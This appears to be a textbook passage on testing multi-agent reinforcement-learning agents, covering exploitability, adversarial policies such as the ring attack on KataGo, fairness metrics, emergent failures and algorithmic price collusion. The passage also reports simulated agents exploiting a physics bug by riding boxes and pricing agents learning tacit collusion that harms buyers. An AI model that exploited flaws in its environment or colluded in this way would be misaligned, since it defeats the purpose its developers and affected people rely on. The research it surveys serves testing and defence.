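An agent can lose without being defective. If a tester counted every loss as a failure, a two-player game without draws would produce exactly one failure each time it was played, even if retraining made both agents far stronger. Some losses are also unavoidable. In Connect Four, for example, the second player always loses to a perfect opponent who opens in the centre.

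### Best responses and exploitability

In a two-player zero-sum game, testers can judge a policy by its average score against the opponent that does best against it. The highest average score that any policy can guarantee is called the value of the game. In rock-paper-scissors, with 1 point for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss, the value is 0. A policy achieves it by choosing each move with equal probability, although it still loses a third of its games on average against any opponent.

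To find out how far a policy falls short, a tester needs a best response, the policy that earns an agent the most against the others' fixed policies. Let u_i(π) be agent i's average return under the joint policy π, and let π_i′ be any policy that agent i could switch to. A measure called NashConv adds up what each agent could gain by switching to its best response while the others stay the same:

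NashConv(π) = Σ_i [max over π_i′ of u_i(π_i′, π_-i) − u_i(π)]

If NashConv is zero, no agent can gain by changing its policy alone, and the joint policy is a Nash equilibrium. *Approximate Exploitability* (Timbers, Lockhart et al., 2020) defines exploitability as NashConv divided by the number of players. If both players in rock-paper-scissors always choose rock, each could earn 1 point instead of 0 by switching to paper, so NashConv is 2 and exploitability is 1. For a single policy, the tester subtracts the policy's return against a best-responding opponent from the value of the game. The value of rock-paper-scissors is 0 and "always rock" earns −1 against paper, so its exploitability is 0 − (−1) = 1.

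A pool of test opponents can hide the fact that a policy is exploitable. Suppose a tester runs "always rock" in rock-paper-scissors against ten opponents that always choose scissors. It wins every game, while the equal-probability policy averages 0. The tester would then prefer "always rock", even though it loses every game to an opponent that always chooses paper, and no opponent can exploit the equal-probability policy.

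A policy with low exploitability can still fail to take full advantage of weak opponents. Timbers and colleagues played a near-equilibrium policy against a poorly trained one at Leduc poker, a very small version of poker. The poorly trained policy was slightly more exploitable than choosing at random (a NashConv of 4.78, compared with 4.74), yet the near-equilibrium policy won only 30% of what it could have won. Developers who want an agent that takes full advantage of beginners need to test for that separately.

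### What a trained attacker can establish

Calculating an exact best response means working through the whole game. This takes about 30 microseconds for Leduc poker but is infeasible for Go, which has roughly 10¹⁷⁰ decision points. In large games, testers therefore freeze the policy they are testing and train an attacker against it, as they would train any single agent.

The attacker cannot win more than a best response would, so its winnings are a lower bound on the policy's exploitability. A successful attack proves that the policy has a weakness, but an attack may fail only because the attacker learned badly.

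Timbers and colleagues measured how much exploitability attackers miss, using three crude poker policies for which they could calculate it exactly. Their own attacker combines learning and search. They compared it with local best response, an older poker tool that looks only a short way ahead. The figures are NashConv values in big blinds (a standard bet) per game.

| Policy under attack | Exact value | Learned attacker | Local best response |
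|---|---|---|---|
| Always folds | 1.50 | 1.50 | 1.50 |
| Always calls | 2.33 | 1.61 | 2.31 |
| Acts at random | 8.80 | 8.71 | 5.69 |

Each attacker missed about a third of the true value against one policy and almost nothing against the others. Local best response did well against the policy that always calls because it assumes its opponent will call. A tester who runs both attackers can use the higher figure, since both are lower bounds on the true value.

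In chess, the learned attacker beat an agent that had trained on 50,000 batches of data, but not versions that had trained on 100,000 or more. Those versions were still beatable, since the finished agent could not beat Stockfish, a standard chess program, above level 5. Timbers and colleagues think the attacker never won a game against them and so had no reward to learn from. A tester without Stockfish for comparison could have mistaken the attacker's failure for evidence of robustness.

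### Opponents that win by playing badly

*Adversarial Policies* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2019) tested attacks on policies in four games between simulated robots. The victim policies had trained in self-play for at least 680 million time steps. Their weights were then fixed, and the attackers trained against them for 20 million time steps, less than 3% as long. The attackers could observe the victims' actions but not their networks.

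In one game, a runner tries to get past a blocker to a finish line. An ordinary blocker won 47% of the time, while the attacker, playing as the blocker, won 86% of the time. It lay contorted on the ground the whole time, and the runner fell over without being touched. To find out why, Gleave and colleagues ran the same games with a "masked" runner, whose input for the blocker's position was held fixed.

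| Blocker | Wins against the normal runner | Wins against the masked runner |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 47% | 78% |
| Trained attacker | 86% | about 1% |

Masking part of what the runner observed made it worse against an ordinary blocker but almost unbeatable against the attacker, so the attack must have worked through those observations. Blockers that lay still or moved at random were also unfamiliar to the runner, but they won less than 1% of games, so unfamiliarity alone does not explain the attack's success.

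The attack was weaker in sumo wrestling, where a robot that falls over loses at once. Against two of the three humanoid wrestlers, the attackers won 62% and 45% of games, less than the best ordinary opponents did. The attackers did poorly in matches between four-legged robots, possibly because these robots have fewer joints with which to mislead an opponent.

These victims were not especially skilled, so better training might have removed the weakness. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) attacked a much stronger victim, KataGo, then the best publicly available Go program. They could run copies of its network but not read its weights. Their first attacker was trained with 0.13% of the computing used to train KataGo, and it won 99.9% of games when KataGo played without search (looking ahead at possible moves).

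The attacker won by getting KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead on points. This worked because of a scoring rule for computer Go that leaves hopeless stones on the board. Timbers and colleagues had found a similar exploit in their own Go agent, and they point out that human players would remove those stones and give the agent the win. KataGo had trained under the computer rule, so the loss was a real failure under that rule, but it would not be one under human scoring.

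Wang and colleagues then stopped KataGo from passing while a pass could still affect the result, and the attacker lost all 1,000 games. They trained a new attacker against the protected version. To avoid the problem Timbers and colleagues had in chess, they started it against early, weaker versions of KataGo and moved to stronger ones as it improved. The new attacker got KataGo to build a ring of stones and then captured it. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at over 99%, often until one move before the capture.

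| KataGo's search per move | Protected against the passing trick? | Games | Attacker's wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | yes | 1,048 | 100% |
| 4,096 steps | yes | 1,052 | 95.7% |
| 1 million steps | no | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million steps | no | 50 | 72% |

With 4,096 steps, KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players. At ten million steps, each move takes over an hour on a high-end home computer. Training the attacker took about 14% as much computation as training KataGo. The attacker loses to human amateurs, so it did not beat KataGo by being good at Go.

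Testing other programs only with the attacker trained on KataGo would have given a misleading result. The attacker won only 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo. But a Go expert on the team learned its strategy from game records and won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot. He also beat Leela Zero without help from a computer, which showed that Leela Zero had the same weakness even though the attacker could not exploit it reliably.

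### Defences and new attacks

In December 2022, KataGo's developer began using positions in which an opponent was carrying out the ring attack as the starting point for 0.08% of KataGo's training games. The attacker from the previous experiment then won none of its 50 games against a newer network, even when that network used only 32 steps of search. After further training, the attacker won 47% of 400 games against the same network, even when it used 4,096 steps.

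Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested versions of KataGo with much more of this training. They also built their own defence by alternating for nine rounds between training an attacker and training KataGo to resist it. The last column of the table compares the attacker's training with the victim's where the paper's main text gives a number.

| Defence | New attack | KataGo's search per move | Attacker's wins | Attacker's share of the victim's computing |
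|---|---|---|---|---|
| Practice positions, to December 2023 | KataGo gives away two stones | 512 | 91% | 6% |
| Practice positions, to December 2023 | ring | 4,096 | 65% | – |
| Practice positions, to May 2024 | larger ring | 65,536 | 56% | – |
| Nine rounds of training | ring, final attacker of the series | 65,536 | 42% | 26% |
| Nine rounds of training | ring, separately trained attacker | 512 | 81% | under 5% |

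After nine rounds of adversarial training, KataGo could beat all eight earlier attackers, but a new attacker trained against the final version won most of its games. A tester who reran only the earlier attackers would have concluded that the defence worked. Old attackers can check whether an old weakness has returned, but they can't rule out new ones. The rings of stones used in the attacks looked only slightly different to people, who found none of them harder to defend against than the others.

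Replacing KataGo's network with a vision transformer did not prevent ring attacks either. Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play is the cause, since an agent that only plays opponents like itself has little reason to explore such positions. One suggested remedy is to train against a varied population of opponents. *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) evaluates two such methods, League and PSRO, in a two-player game and reports that they generally produced less exploitable policies than single-player training. But a newly trained attacker eventually won more than half its games against every policy.

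Labelling these defences only as "exploitable" hides most of the differences between them. Timbers and colleagues point out that a strong chess player who always loses to one clever line is exactly as exploitable as a player who always resigns. They suggest also measuring how much training an attacker needs. By that measure, more search helped KataGo. When Tseng and colleagues quadrupled its search to 1,024 steps, their attacker needed slightly more than four times as much computing to exploit it.

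### Looking for different ways to win

An attacker that has found one reliable way to win gets no extra reward for finding another. Wang and colleagues found the ring attack only after blocking the passing trick. If they had stopped at the first success, they would have reported a scoring problem and missed a much more serious one.

*Diversity-oriented testing for competitive game agent via constraint-guided adversarial agent training* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presents AdvTest, which adds constraints during the attacker's training to steer it towards different ways of beating the same agent. For example, if an attacker always won a battle by rushing the enemy base, a constraint might penalise early attacks. The tester has to choose constraints that suit the game and decide when and in what order to add them. On four maps of the strategy game StarCraft II, AdvTest exposed more diverse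 failures than the existing methods that Ma and colleagues compared it with.

Finding varied ways to win is more useful to a developer than winning often, because fixing one weakness may leave the others. But the constraints determine how the wins vary, so constraints on timing would probably not reveal a weakness that depends on where the enemy stands.

MADRID, a method in *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025), searches for varied situations in which a policy does badly, rather than training an attacker. This is faster and works with any type of agent, but a tester would still have to show that an opponent could bring about such a situation in an actual game.

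### Opponents the policy may never meet

Go players had used KataGo since 2019, and Wang and colleagues knew of nobody who had exploited these weaknesses before they did. KataGo would have scored very well in a test against typical opponents, and that score would have accurately reflected how it performed for its users at the time. One could argue that losing to a specially trained opponent is not a bug, because users were so unlikely to encounter one.

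Unlike natural hazards such as meteorites, opponents can learn to exploit a policy. After Wang and colleagues published the ring attack, other people used it to beat several leading Go programs. In financial trading, anyone who finds a weakness in a policy can profit from it, so traders have a reason to look for one. A tester who samples only past opponents assumes that future ones will not react to the policy.

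The attackers in these experiments trained against a frozen copy of the victim, which an opponent of a private system may not have. But the Go expert learned the attack from game records alone. The test result should therefore state what access the attacker had and how much computing power it used, so that users can judge whether their own opponents could do the same.

Even a known weakness may not be worth repairing. Gleave and colleagues retrained their runner against a mixture of the attacker and an ordinary blocker. The attacker's win rate fell from 87% to about 10%, but the ordinary blocker's rose from 48% to 57%. If these are the only two opponents, retraining improves the runner's overall results only if it meets the attacker in more than about one game in ten. Gleave and colleagues also trained a new attacker, which learned to trip the retrained runner and beat it at least as often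 as the old attacker had beaten the original.

Exploitability is a poor standard outside zero-sum games. Gleave and colleagues note that even the best possible driving policy may be exploitable, because another driver can cause a crash on purpose. Someone testing a driving policy has to ask whether a different policy could have avoided the crash, just as they would when testing a single agent.

### Rankings that run in a circle

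Testers often rank policies by their average result against a pool of policies. This ranking depends on which policies are in the pool. If A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, adding a copy of one of them can change which policy ranks first. In the table, each policy plays every member of the pool, including itself.

| Policy | Average against rock, paper, scissors | Average with a second scissors in the pool |
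|---|---|---|
| Always rock | 0 | +0.25 |
| Always scissors | 0 | 0 |
| Always paper | 0 | −0.25 |

The second scissors player puts rock on top, although nobody has learned anything new. A second paper player would have put scissors on top.

Such circles can include strong policies. Wang and colleagues cite an argument that the ranking of players in real games becomes more consistent as their skill increases, but in their own experiment KataGo beat human amateurs, the attacker beat KataGo, and the amateurs beat the attacker. If a tester put one of each in a pool and then added a second copy of the attacker, the amateur would rank above KataGo.

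Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues (2018), in *Re-evaluating Evaluation*, proposed Nash averaging to deal with copies. The tester arranges the results of all pairings in a table A and imagines a further game, in which two players each choose a policy from the pool and receive its result against the other's choice. The tester finds the equilibrium of this game, a set of probabilities p, choosing the most evenly spread one if there are several. Each policy's score is its average result against opponents drawn with those probabilities:

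score = A p

With two scissors players in the pool, p is 1/3 for rock, 1/3 for paper and 1/6 for each scissors player. The copies share the weight that one scissors player would have had, and every policy scores 0, no matter how many copies are added.

The scores also can't rank the policies that have a positive probability in the equilibrium, because those policies all get zero. KataGo, the attacker and the amateur would tie, which is little help to someone choosing a practice partner. The scores can also depend on tiny differences in win rate. In a pool of two policies, one that beats the other in 51% of games gets all the weight, and a few more games could reverse the order.

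Nash averaging also ignores how often users will meet each opponent, so a weak but common type of opponent may get no weight. The method can't account for policies missing from the pool either. If the pool contains only rock and scissors, rock gets all the weight and the top score, even though it would lose to paper.

### Searching for unfair outcomes

Many systems fall between pure competition and a shared goal. Several delivery robots with different owners may all benefit from clear corridors, but each owner also wants their own robot to get work. The total reward can be high while one robot gets almost nothing. Wang and Xie designed FairTest to find episodes like this. It measures how evenly the agents share the reward with Jain's fairness index:

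J = (x₁ + … + x_N)² / [N(x₁² + … + x_N²)]

Here x_i is agent i's total reward in the episode and N is the number of agents. If no reward is negative, J ranges from 1/N, when one agent gets all the reward, to 1, when all agents get the same amount. An episode fails if J is at or below a threshold θ.

FairTest looks for failures with a genetic search, which repeats these steps in three rounds:

1. Run the trained team 7,500 times from random starts.
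2. Keep 1,500 episodes, favouring those that a classifier predicts to be unfair and those in which the agents were nearly indifferent between actions.
3. Create new episodes from them. One method joins two episodes, as STARLA does. The other returns to a random step, changes the agents' positions and speeds, and runs the team from there.
4. Select the next set by measured fairness, predicted fairness and indifference, and repeat from step 3 for three generations.

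Wang and Xie measure each agent's indifference between actions by converting its Q-values into probabilities and adding up the squares of those probabilities. The sum is close to 1 if one action has nearly all the probability and 0.5 if two actions have half each.

The classifier is a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees. Wang and Xie tested it on the predator-prey chase by measuring how often it ranks a fair episode above an unfair one. It did so 88% of the time for one team and 85% for the other when given only a coarse version of the agents' Q-values. When it was also given each agent's total reward and several measures of inequality, the figures rose to 99.7% and 95.5%. The tester can calculate J exactly from those same totals, so these higher figures are less impressive than they look. FairTest has already run the 7,500 candidates, so the tester could measure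 their fairness directly instead of estimating it with the classifier.

Wang and Xie compared FairTest with random testing, MASTest, STARLA and GMT, which generates starting states with a diffusion model. They used three tasks: three agents covering landmarks, three agents gathering food, and three predators chasing a prey. For each task they trained one team with QMIX and one with IQL, in which every agent learns independently. The table gives the average number of unfair episodes over ten runs of each method, with a stated budget of 18,000 episodes per run.

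| Task and training | Random | GMT | MASTest | STARLA | FairTest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landmarks, IQL | 84 | 546 | 1 | 39 | 1,127 |
| Landmarks, QMIX | 96 | 736 | 35 | 44 | 1,055 |
| Food, IQL | 4,702 | 6,576 | 4,323 | 2,304 | 20,592 |
| Food, QMIX | 4,707 | 6,369 | 4,040 | 1,555 | 19,403 |
| Chase, IQL | 883 | 499 | 50 | 202 | 4,523 |
| Chase, QMIX | 433 | 273 | 47 | 238 | 1,931 |

FairTest found the most failures in every row, but two of its counts, 20,592 and 19,403, are impossible if it ran only 18,000 episodes. The budget probably leaves out the 7,500 candidates that FairTest runs at the start of each round. These add up to 22,500 episodes, so FairTest would have run about 40,500, which is 2.25 times as many as the other methods.

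If the other methods had found failures at the same rate over 40,500 episodes, GMT would have overtaken FairTest on the landmark task, with about 1,660 failures to FairTest's 1,230. FairTest would still lead on the other two tasks, with roughly 1.4 times as many failures on the food task and twice as many on the chase task. This correction is rough, but it leaves little support for the claim that FairTest finds 221% more failures on average than the strongest alternative.

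Most of FairTest's advantage comes from the selection in step 2. Without it, FairTest found 1,046 and 469 failures in the chase, not many more than random testing. In three of the six rows, GMT's failures covered more of the possible states than FairTest's, so FairTest is better at producing many unfair episodes than varied ones.

### What Jain's index measures

The thresholds were 0.67 for food and 0.80 for the other two tasks. Wang and Xie set them by looking at random runs of the trained teams, so that failures would be clearly unfair but not too common. In the food task, 0.67 is the score when two agents share everything equally and the third gets nothing. About a quarter of random episodes in that task scored 0.67 or lower.

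Suppose three agents earn 10, 10 and 1. Jain's fairness index is then J = 21² / (3 × 201) ≈ 0.73, which passes in the food task and fails in the others. If the environment also gives each agent 10 points for taking part, the rewards become 20, 20 and 11, and J rises to 0.94. The third agent is still 9 points behind, and if the bonus doesn't depend on what the agents do, it doesn't change their incentives. A tester could therefore turn a failure into a pass by adding the same constant to each agent's total reward.

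This matters in the chase, where every reward is a negative distance. If the predators' totals are −1, −1 and −4, J is 0.67 and the episode fails. If all three do far worse, with totals of −101, −101 and −104, J is almost exactly 1. The gaps between the predators are the same in both cases, but the team that stayed closer to the prey gets the lower score.

Jain's fairness index, J, can fall below its usual minimum when some rewards are positive and others negative. For three agents with nonnegative rewards, the minimum is 1/3, but rewards of 10, −10 and 1 give 1² / (3 × 201) ≈ 0.002. If every reward is zero, J is 0/0, which is undefined. To use the index, a tester needs rewards that have a meaningful zero and can't be negative, such as the number of deliveries each robot made.

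An even split is not always the fairest. Rewards of 1, 1 and 1 get a perfect score for equality, although 10, 10 and 1 would leave two agents better off and none worse off. In the food task, one agent is at level 2 and the others are at level 1, so an equal share may give the stronger agent less than it contributed. Two robots that take turns going through a doorway first may share the advantage equally over a week, even though each episode looks unfair.

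FairTest also doesn't check whether a fairer outcome was possible. If a predator starts far behind the others, its total reward will be lower under any policy. Changing the agents' positions partway through an episode can create such situations, including some that the team would never reach on its own. To count an unfair episode as a defect, the tester would have to show that another joint policy could have shared the rewards more evenly without an unacceptable loss to the team.

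### When a new road makes everyone slower

When agents have different interests, improving the environment can make all of them worse off. The best-known example is Braess's paradox. Suppose 4,000 drivers travel from Start to End every morning, through either town A or town B. The roads from Start to A and from B to End are narrow and take T/100 minutes when T drivers use them. The roads from A to End and from Start to B are wide and always take 45 minutes.

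If half the drivers take each route, everyone needs 2,000/100 + 45 = 65 minutes, and nobody can save time by switching. Now the city opens a link from A to B that takes no time to cross. A driver who uses both narrow roads and the link needs about 40 minutes while the others keep to their old routes. But everyone has the same incentive, and once all 4,000 drivers do this, each narrow road takes 40 minutes and the journey takes 80. Returning to an old route would take 40 + 45 = 85 minutes, so nobody switches back.

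The new link makes the environment easier in the sense of the previous section's metamorphic relation, since every old combination of routes is still available and takes as long as before. If one company's policy routes all 4,000 cars, the extra 15 minutes are a defect, because the company could have kept the old routes.

When drivers choose their routes independently and the journey takes 80 minutes, each driver's policy is a best response to the others, so a tester can't attribute the delay to any one policy. NashConv, which adds up the time each driver could save by switching routes alone, is zero. If the drivers had kept to the 65-minute routes after the link opened, each could have saved almost 25 minutes, and NashConv would have been nearly 100,000 minutes. A tester who compared the two outcomes by NashConv would therefore prefer the 80-minute journey, even though it takes every driver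 15 minutes longer.

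## Failures that arise only from interaction

In an emergent failure, every agent passes its own tests but the system they form fails. In the road example, all 4,000 drivers took the quickest route available after the new link opened, and all of them arrived later than before. A tester who checked the drivers one at a time would pass every one, because the delay appears only when they drive together.

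To state this precisely, let TC_i be agent i's own failure criterion and TC_G a criterion for the whole system, such as "no journey takes longer than 70 minutes". In an isolated test, the tester runs agent i with stand-ins σ_-i, which may be simple scripts, recordings or nobody at all. A test case x reveals an emergent failure if

TC_i(exec(x, π_i, σ_-i)) = 0 for every agent i, but TC_G(exec(x, π)) = 1

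where 0 is a pass and 1 a failure. Altmann, Schönberger and colleagues (2024), in *Emergence in Multi-Agent Systems*, use a similar condition. They call a property emergent if

F(π) ≠ F(π₁) ∧ … ∧ F(π_N)

where F is true if the behaviour meets the specification and ∧ means "and". Their condition also covers pleasant surprises, such as two robots that together lift a crate neither could lift alone.

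### Why passes do not add up

An agent faces different co-players in the system test than in the isolated tests. Suppose four self-driving cars follow the rule "give way to the car on your right". A car that reaches a crossroads alone drives straight across. If two or three cars arrive at once, at least one has nobody on its right, so it goes and the others follow. If four arrive at once, one from each direction, each waits for the car on its right and none moves. A tester could try every group of one, two and three cars without seeing this deadlock.

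Each pass depends on a condition, in this case that some car has nothing on its right. Agents that passed separately can be expected to work together only if their joint run meets the conditions under which each one passed. In the earlier doorway mismatch, both robots had passed with partners that waited, but neither robot waited itself. With a learned policy, the tester usually doesn't know the condition and knows only which stand-in partners the policy passed with.

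Testers may also need a different criterion for failure. They could find the deadlock at the crossroads by rerunning each car's own test in traffic, because no car gets across. The drivers on the new road still meet their own criterion, since each takes the quickest route available, so finding that failure requires a criterion for the whole network.

Isolated tests also assume that the agents really are isolated. Agents that share a disk or network may be able to influence each other, so the tester has to check this assumption.

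### Local goals that miss the global goal

Developers often start with a goal for the whole system, such as collecting all the coins quickly, and have to turn it into a separate reward for each agent. Altmann and colleagues argue that this step can cause emergent failures even if training works perfectly, because the separate rewards only approximate the original goal.

Altmann and colleagues demonstrated this with two agents on small grids. Each agent loses 1 point per step and gains 50 for reaching a target. The learning agents observe their own position and that of their nearest target, but not each other. They were trained separately and then run together, as a factory might do with robots from different suppliers. The researchers repeated the tests with planning agents, which compute a short route instead of learning one.

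In one grid, two agents start in different rooms, and each has to reach a target in the other. The doorway between the rooms is equally far from both agents. Each agent takes the shortest path, they meet in the doorway, and neither can pass. The episode ends at the 30-step limit with neither target reached.

Altmann and colleagues resolved the deadlock by giving the learning agents an extra target to visit when both were equally far from their goals. One agent then made a two-step detour, and the pair finished in 13 steps on average. For the planning agents, they changed the step costs in different parts of the grid so that the two routes had different lengths, and the pair finished in 16.8 steps. Tested alone, the agent that makes the detour is slower than before, so a developer who compared the two versions only in isolated tests would reject the repair.

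In the other grid, two agents have to collect five coins. Both head for the same coin, the closer agent gets it, and both then head for the next one. One agent collects all five coins in 20 steps while the other trails behind and collects none. After the repair, the trailing agent collects two coins and its partner three. The chase occurred in 15 of 20 random arrangements of coins, and the repairs saved at least four steps on average. Since the agents collect every coin even during a chase, a tester who checked only whether the coins were gone would miss the wasted steps.

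The experiment's design nearly guarantees these failures, because the agents cannot observe each other. The results show how an emergent failure can arise, but not how common such failures are among agents that can see and react to their neighbours. Training was also unreliable, and only 6 of the 10 learning runs for the two-room grid succeeded.

### Overusing a shared resource

A group can also fail because its members pursue their own rewards well. Suppose an agent can pick an apple now for 1 point, but picking it prevents three apples from growing later. An agent alone in the orchard would lose 2 points overall by picking the apple, so it leaves it on the tree. If twelve agents share the later apples equally, the picker's share of the loss is only 3/12 = 0.25 points, so it gains by picking now. If every agent does this, they all end up with less, which economists call the tragedy of the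 commons.

Perolat, Beattie and colleagues (2017) built a simulated orchard in *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation*. Apples grow back faster when there are more apples nearby, and if agents strip an area completely, nothing grows there until the next episode. Agents can also fire a beam that removes another agent from the game for 25 steps, but firing it earns no reward.

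A single agent on a small map learned to harvest apples efficiently while leaving enough for regrowth, so it would pass a single-agent test. On a larger map, a group of independently learning agents went through three phases.

| Training episodes | Behaviour | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Up to about 900 | Agents wander at random, then learn to find apples | Apples stay plentiful |
| About 900 to 1,500 | Each agent harvests as fast as it can | Apples run out about halfway through the episode, and the catch falls to less than half its starting level |
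| After about 1,500 | Agents use the beam on each other | Apples last, and the catch recovers to slightly above its starting level |

In the middle phase, the agents were better at finding apples than when they started, but they collected fewer. A test after 800 episodes would therefore have been a poor guide to the group's behaviour after 1,400. The recovery depended on the beam, which kept some agents out of the orchard at any given time. When Perolat and colleagues disabled it, the agents learned to behave much less sustainably. *Eco-evolutionary Dynamics of Non-episodic Neuroevolution in Large Multi-agent Environments* (2023) likewise concludes from earlier work that groups of learning agents need an added mechanism, such as punishment or reputation, to avoid the tragedy.

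Perolat and colleagues found that one agent's return was a poor indicator of how the group did, so they tracked four measures: the total harvest of apples, how equally the agents shared it, how often agents were out of the game, and sustainability. Sustainability is the average step at which the agents collect their apples. It is about 500 if they collect at a steady rate for all 1,000 steps, and about 250 if they strip the orchard at a steady rate by step 500. A tester could use a drop in this number as a warning while the total harvest still looks acceptable.

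Scarcity can cause a different kind of failure even when the resource always grows back. Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, trained pairs of agents in Gathering, a game where apples return after a fixed delay. An agent hit twice by its rival's beam is removed from the game for a while, and hits again earn no reward. The agents rarely fired when apples returned quickly. They became highly aggressive when apples were scarce or a hit removed the rival for a long time.

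To find out whether the game was a social dilemma, Leibo and colleagues took peaceful policies from the easy conditions and aggressive ones from the harsh conditions and paired them in every combination. They compared four average returns: R when both agents are peaceful, P when both are aggressive, T for an aggressive agent with a peaceful partner, and S for that partner. In a social dilemma, R is greater than both P and S, and 2R is greater than T + S, but an agent still has a reason to be aggressive, which may be greed (T > R), fear (P > S) or both. Most of the dilemmas they found in Gathering involved both.

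Leibo and colleagues also found that agents with larger networks were more aggressive in Gathering, probably because aiming at a moving rival is harder to learn than picking apples. In a hunting game where cooperation was the harder skill, larger networks made the agents more cooperative. A developer who switches to a larger network therefore can't assume the group will behave better, even if each agent does better alone.

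### Prices that rise without an agreement

The failure in the orchard hurt the agents themselves, but when pricing algorithms compete, both sellers may do well while their customers pay too much. Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, simulated sellers that set prices simultaneously in repeated rounds. Each seller used Q-learning, which keeps a table of the expected profit from every price in every situation and updates one entry per round. The sellers could remember recent prices but could not communicate, and nobody had instructed them to cooperate.

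Calvano and colleagues ran 1,000 sessions for each set of conditions. Prices typically settled somewhat below the monopoly price but well above the competitive price, at which no seller could gain by changing its price in a single round. The effect weakened with more sellers but was still substantial with three or four.

Testing one of these algorithms against a rival with fixed or random prices would not reveal the problem, because such a rival never responds to a price cut. Running two learning sellers together reveals it only if the tester compares their prices with the competitive level. Judging the sellers by their profits would miss the problem, since both earn more than they would under competition. The buyers' losses don't appear in any agent's reward, because the buyers are not agents in the game.

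High prices alone don't show why sellers keep them high. To economists, collusion means that sellers punish price cuts, which makes the cuts unprofitable. Suppose two sellers each earn 10 a day at a high price, and one could earn 14 for a day by undercutting the other. If the rival responds with a price war that leaves both earning 6 a day for the next four days, the cut gains 4 and costs 16. If the rival does nothing, the cut is profitable, and the seller charges the high price only because it has not learned that undercutting earns more. Calvano and colleagues point to an earlier simulation in which algorithms with no memory of past actions restricted output even more than those with memory. Without memory, they could not punish price cuts, so their high prices probably resulted from a failure to learn.

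A tester can distinguish these explanations by forcing one seller to cut its price for a single round and letting both policies respond. Frick (2026), in *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing*, ran this test with soft actor-critic, a newer algorithm in which one neural network estimates future profit and another chooses the price. In 36% of cases, punishment by the rival made the cut unprofitable. This figure is a share of simulations in the abstract but a share of the price cuts tested in the introduction, so it is unclear in how many simulated markets neither seller could gain from a cut. In the remaining cases, a cut usually gained only hundredths of a percent.

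Frick studied whether collusion can emerge quickly enough to matter. Calvano's sellers needed about a million rounds, or more than a century if prices change every hour, whereas Frick's needed about 50,000 rounds, or six years. Frick also describes a study of German petrol stations by Assad and colleagues, in which margins rose by almost a third over a couple of years when nearby competitors all adopted pricing algorithms, but did not change significantly when only one station did. This pattern fits an emergent failure, but since firms rarely disclose their software, it does not show that the stations' algorithms learned to punish price cuts.

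The simulated result is also fragile. *Algorithmic collusion* (2021), a critical review, rates the finding by Calvano and colleagues only a "weak positive". According to *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* (2024), collusion between Q-learning sellers disappears if they try enough random prices. *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* (2025) points out that there is also little evidence that firms use Q-learning to set prices. Frick's results weaken this objection by showing that a different algorithm can also collude, but they come from the same simplified market with two identical sellers.

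*Algorithmic Collusion is Algorithm Orchestration* (2025) cites experiments in which prices fell to competitive levels when the algorithms met opponents from outside their training, so the high prices depended on partners that had learned together. A tester who used cross-play, pairing sellers from separate training runs, could therefore see competitive prices and pass sellers that might learn to collude if they stayed in one market for long enough. Self-play can reveal this failure in pricing algorithms.

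### Exploits that opponents make worthwhile

Competition can also lead agents to exploit errors in the simulator. In *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2020) trained agents to play hide-and-seek in a simulation with movable boxes and ramps. The hiders learned to build shelters out of boxes, and the seekers learned to use ramps to get over the walls. The hiders then locked the ramps far from their shelter. In response, the seekers used a locked ramp to climb onto a box and rode the box to the shelter, which worked because the simulator let an agent move a box it was holding while standing on top of it.

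The simulator error that let seekers ride boxes was there from the start, but seekers gained nothing by exploiting it until the hiders had blocked the easier ways in. A tester who ran the seeker alone, or against hiders from early in training, would probably never have seen it. Whether riding a box is a failure depends on the purpose of the policy. It may be harmless in a video game, but a physical robot with this policy would fail because the box wouldn't move while the robot stood on it.

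### Teammates that stop working

The lazy agent problem, mentioned earlier, also arises from interaction. Suppose robot 1 packs 10 boxes an hour on its own. Robot 2 is still clumsy and gets in the way when it tries to help, so the pair packs only 8. With practice, they could pack 16. Both robots receive the team's reward, which is 10 when robot 2 stands still and 8 when it tries to help, so robot 2 learns to stand still and never gets the practice. *Value-Decomposition Networks For Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning* (Sunehag, Lever and colleagues, 2017), which introduced VDN, describes agents that stopped learning for this reason.

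If robot 2 always stands still, testing it alone reveals the problem at once, but a team test may pass because robot 1 does the work. If robot 2 packs boxes when alone and stops only when robot 1 is nearby, it also passes the isolated test. Its inactivity is then an emergent failure if the team packs fewer boxes than the warehouse needs. To detect the inactivity, the tester has to run the robots together and record what each one does, not just how many boxes the team packs.

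### Provoking a group into failure

The failures described so far appeared during training or in ordinary runs. Testers can also search for such failures by training other agents to provoke them. Kidney and Denzinger did this in *Testing the limits of emergent behavior in MAS* (2006), using rescue robots in a simulated earthquake. The tested agents were student-written programs rather than learned policies, but the method needs no access to their code.

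Kidney and Denzinger tested two agents that had 50 rounds to dig out survivors, some of whom could be freed only by several robots working together. Two attackers shared each world with them, and each followed a fixed list of 50 actions. An evolutionary search started with seven pairs of lists, then kept the best and combined or changed them for ten generations. To make better use of the few runs, it could also change the attackers' actions just before the tested team scored a point. Kidney and Denzinger ran the search once to find attackers that kept the team's score low and once to find helpers that raised it. One search took about five hours.

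| World | Tested team alone | With a second copy of the team | With helpers | With attackers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Special 1 | 6 | 5 | 7 | 2 |
| Special 2 | 4 | 8 | 8 | 4 |
| Special 3 | 8 | 6 | 9 | 1 |
| Random 1 | 11 | 8 | 12 | 6 |
| Random 2 | 12 | 9 | 13 | 8 |
| Random 3 | 14 | 11 | 16 | 10 |

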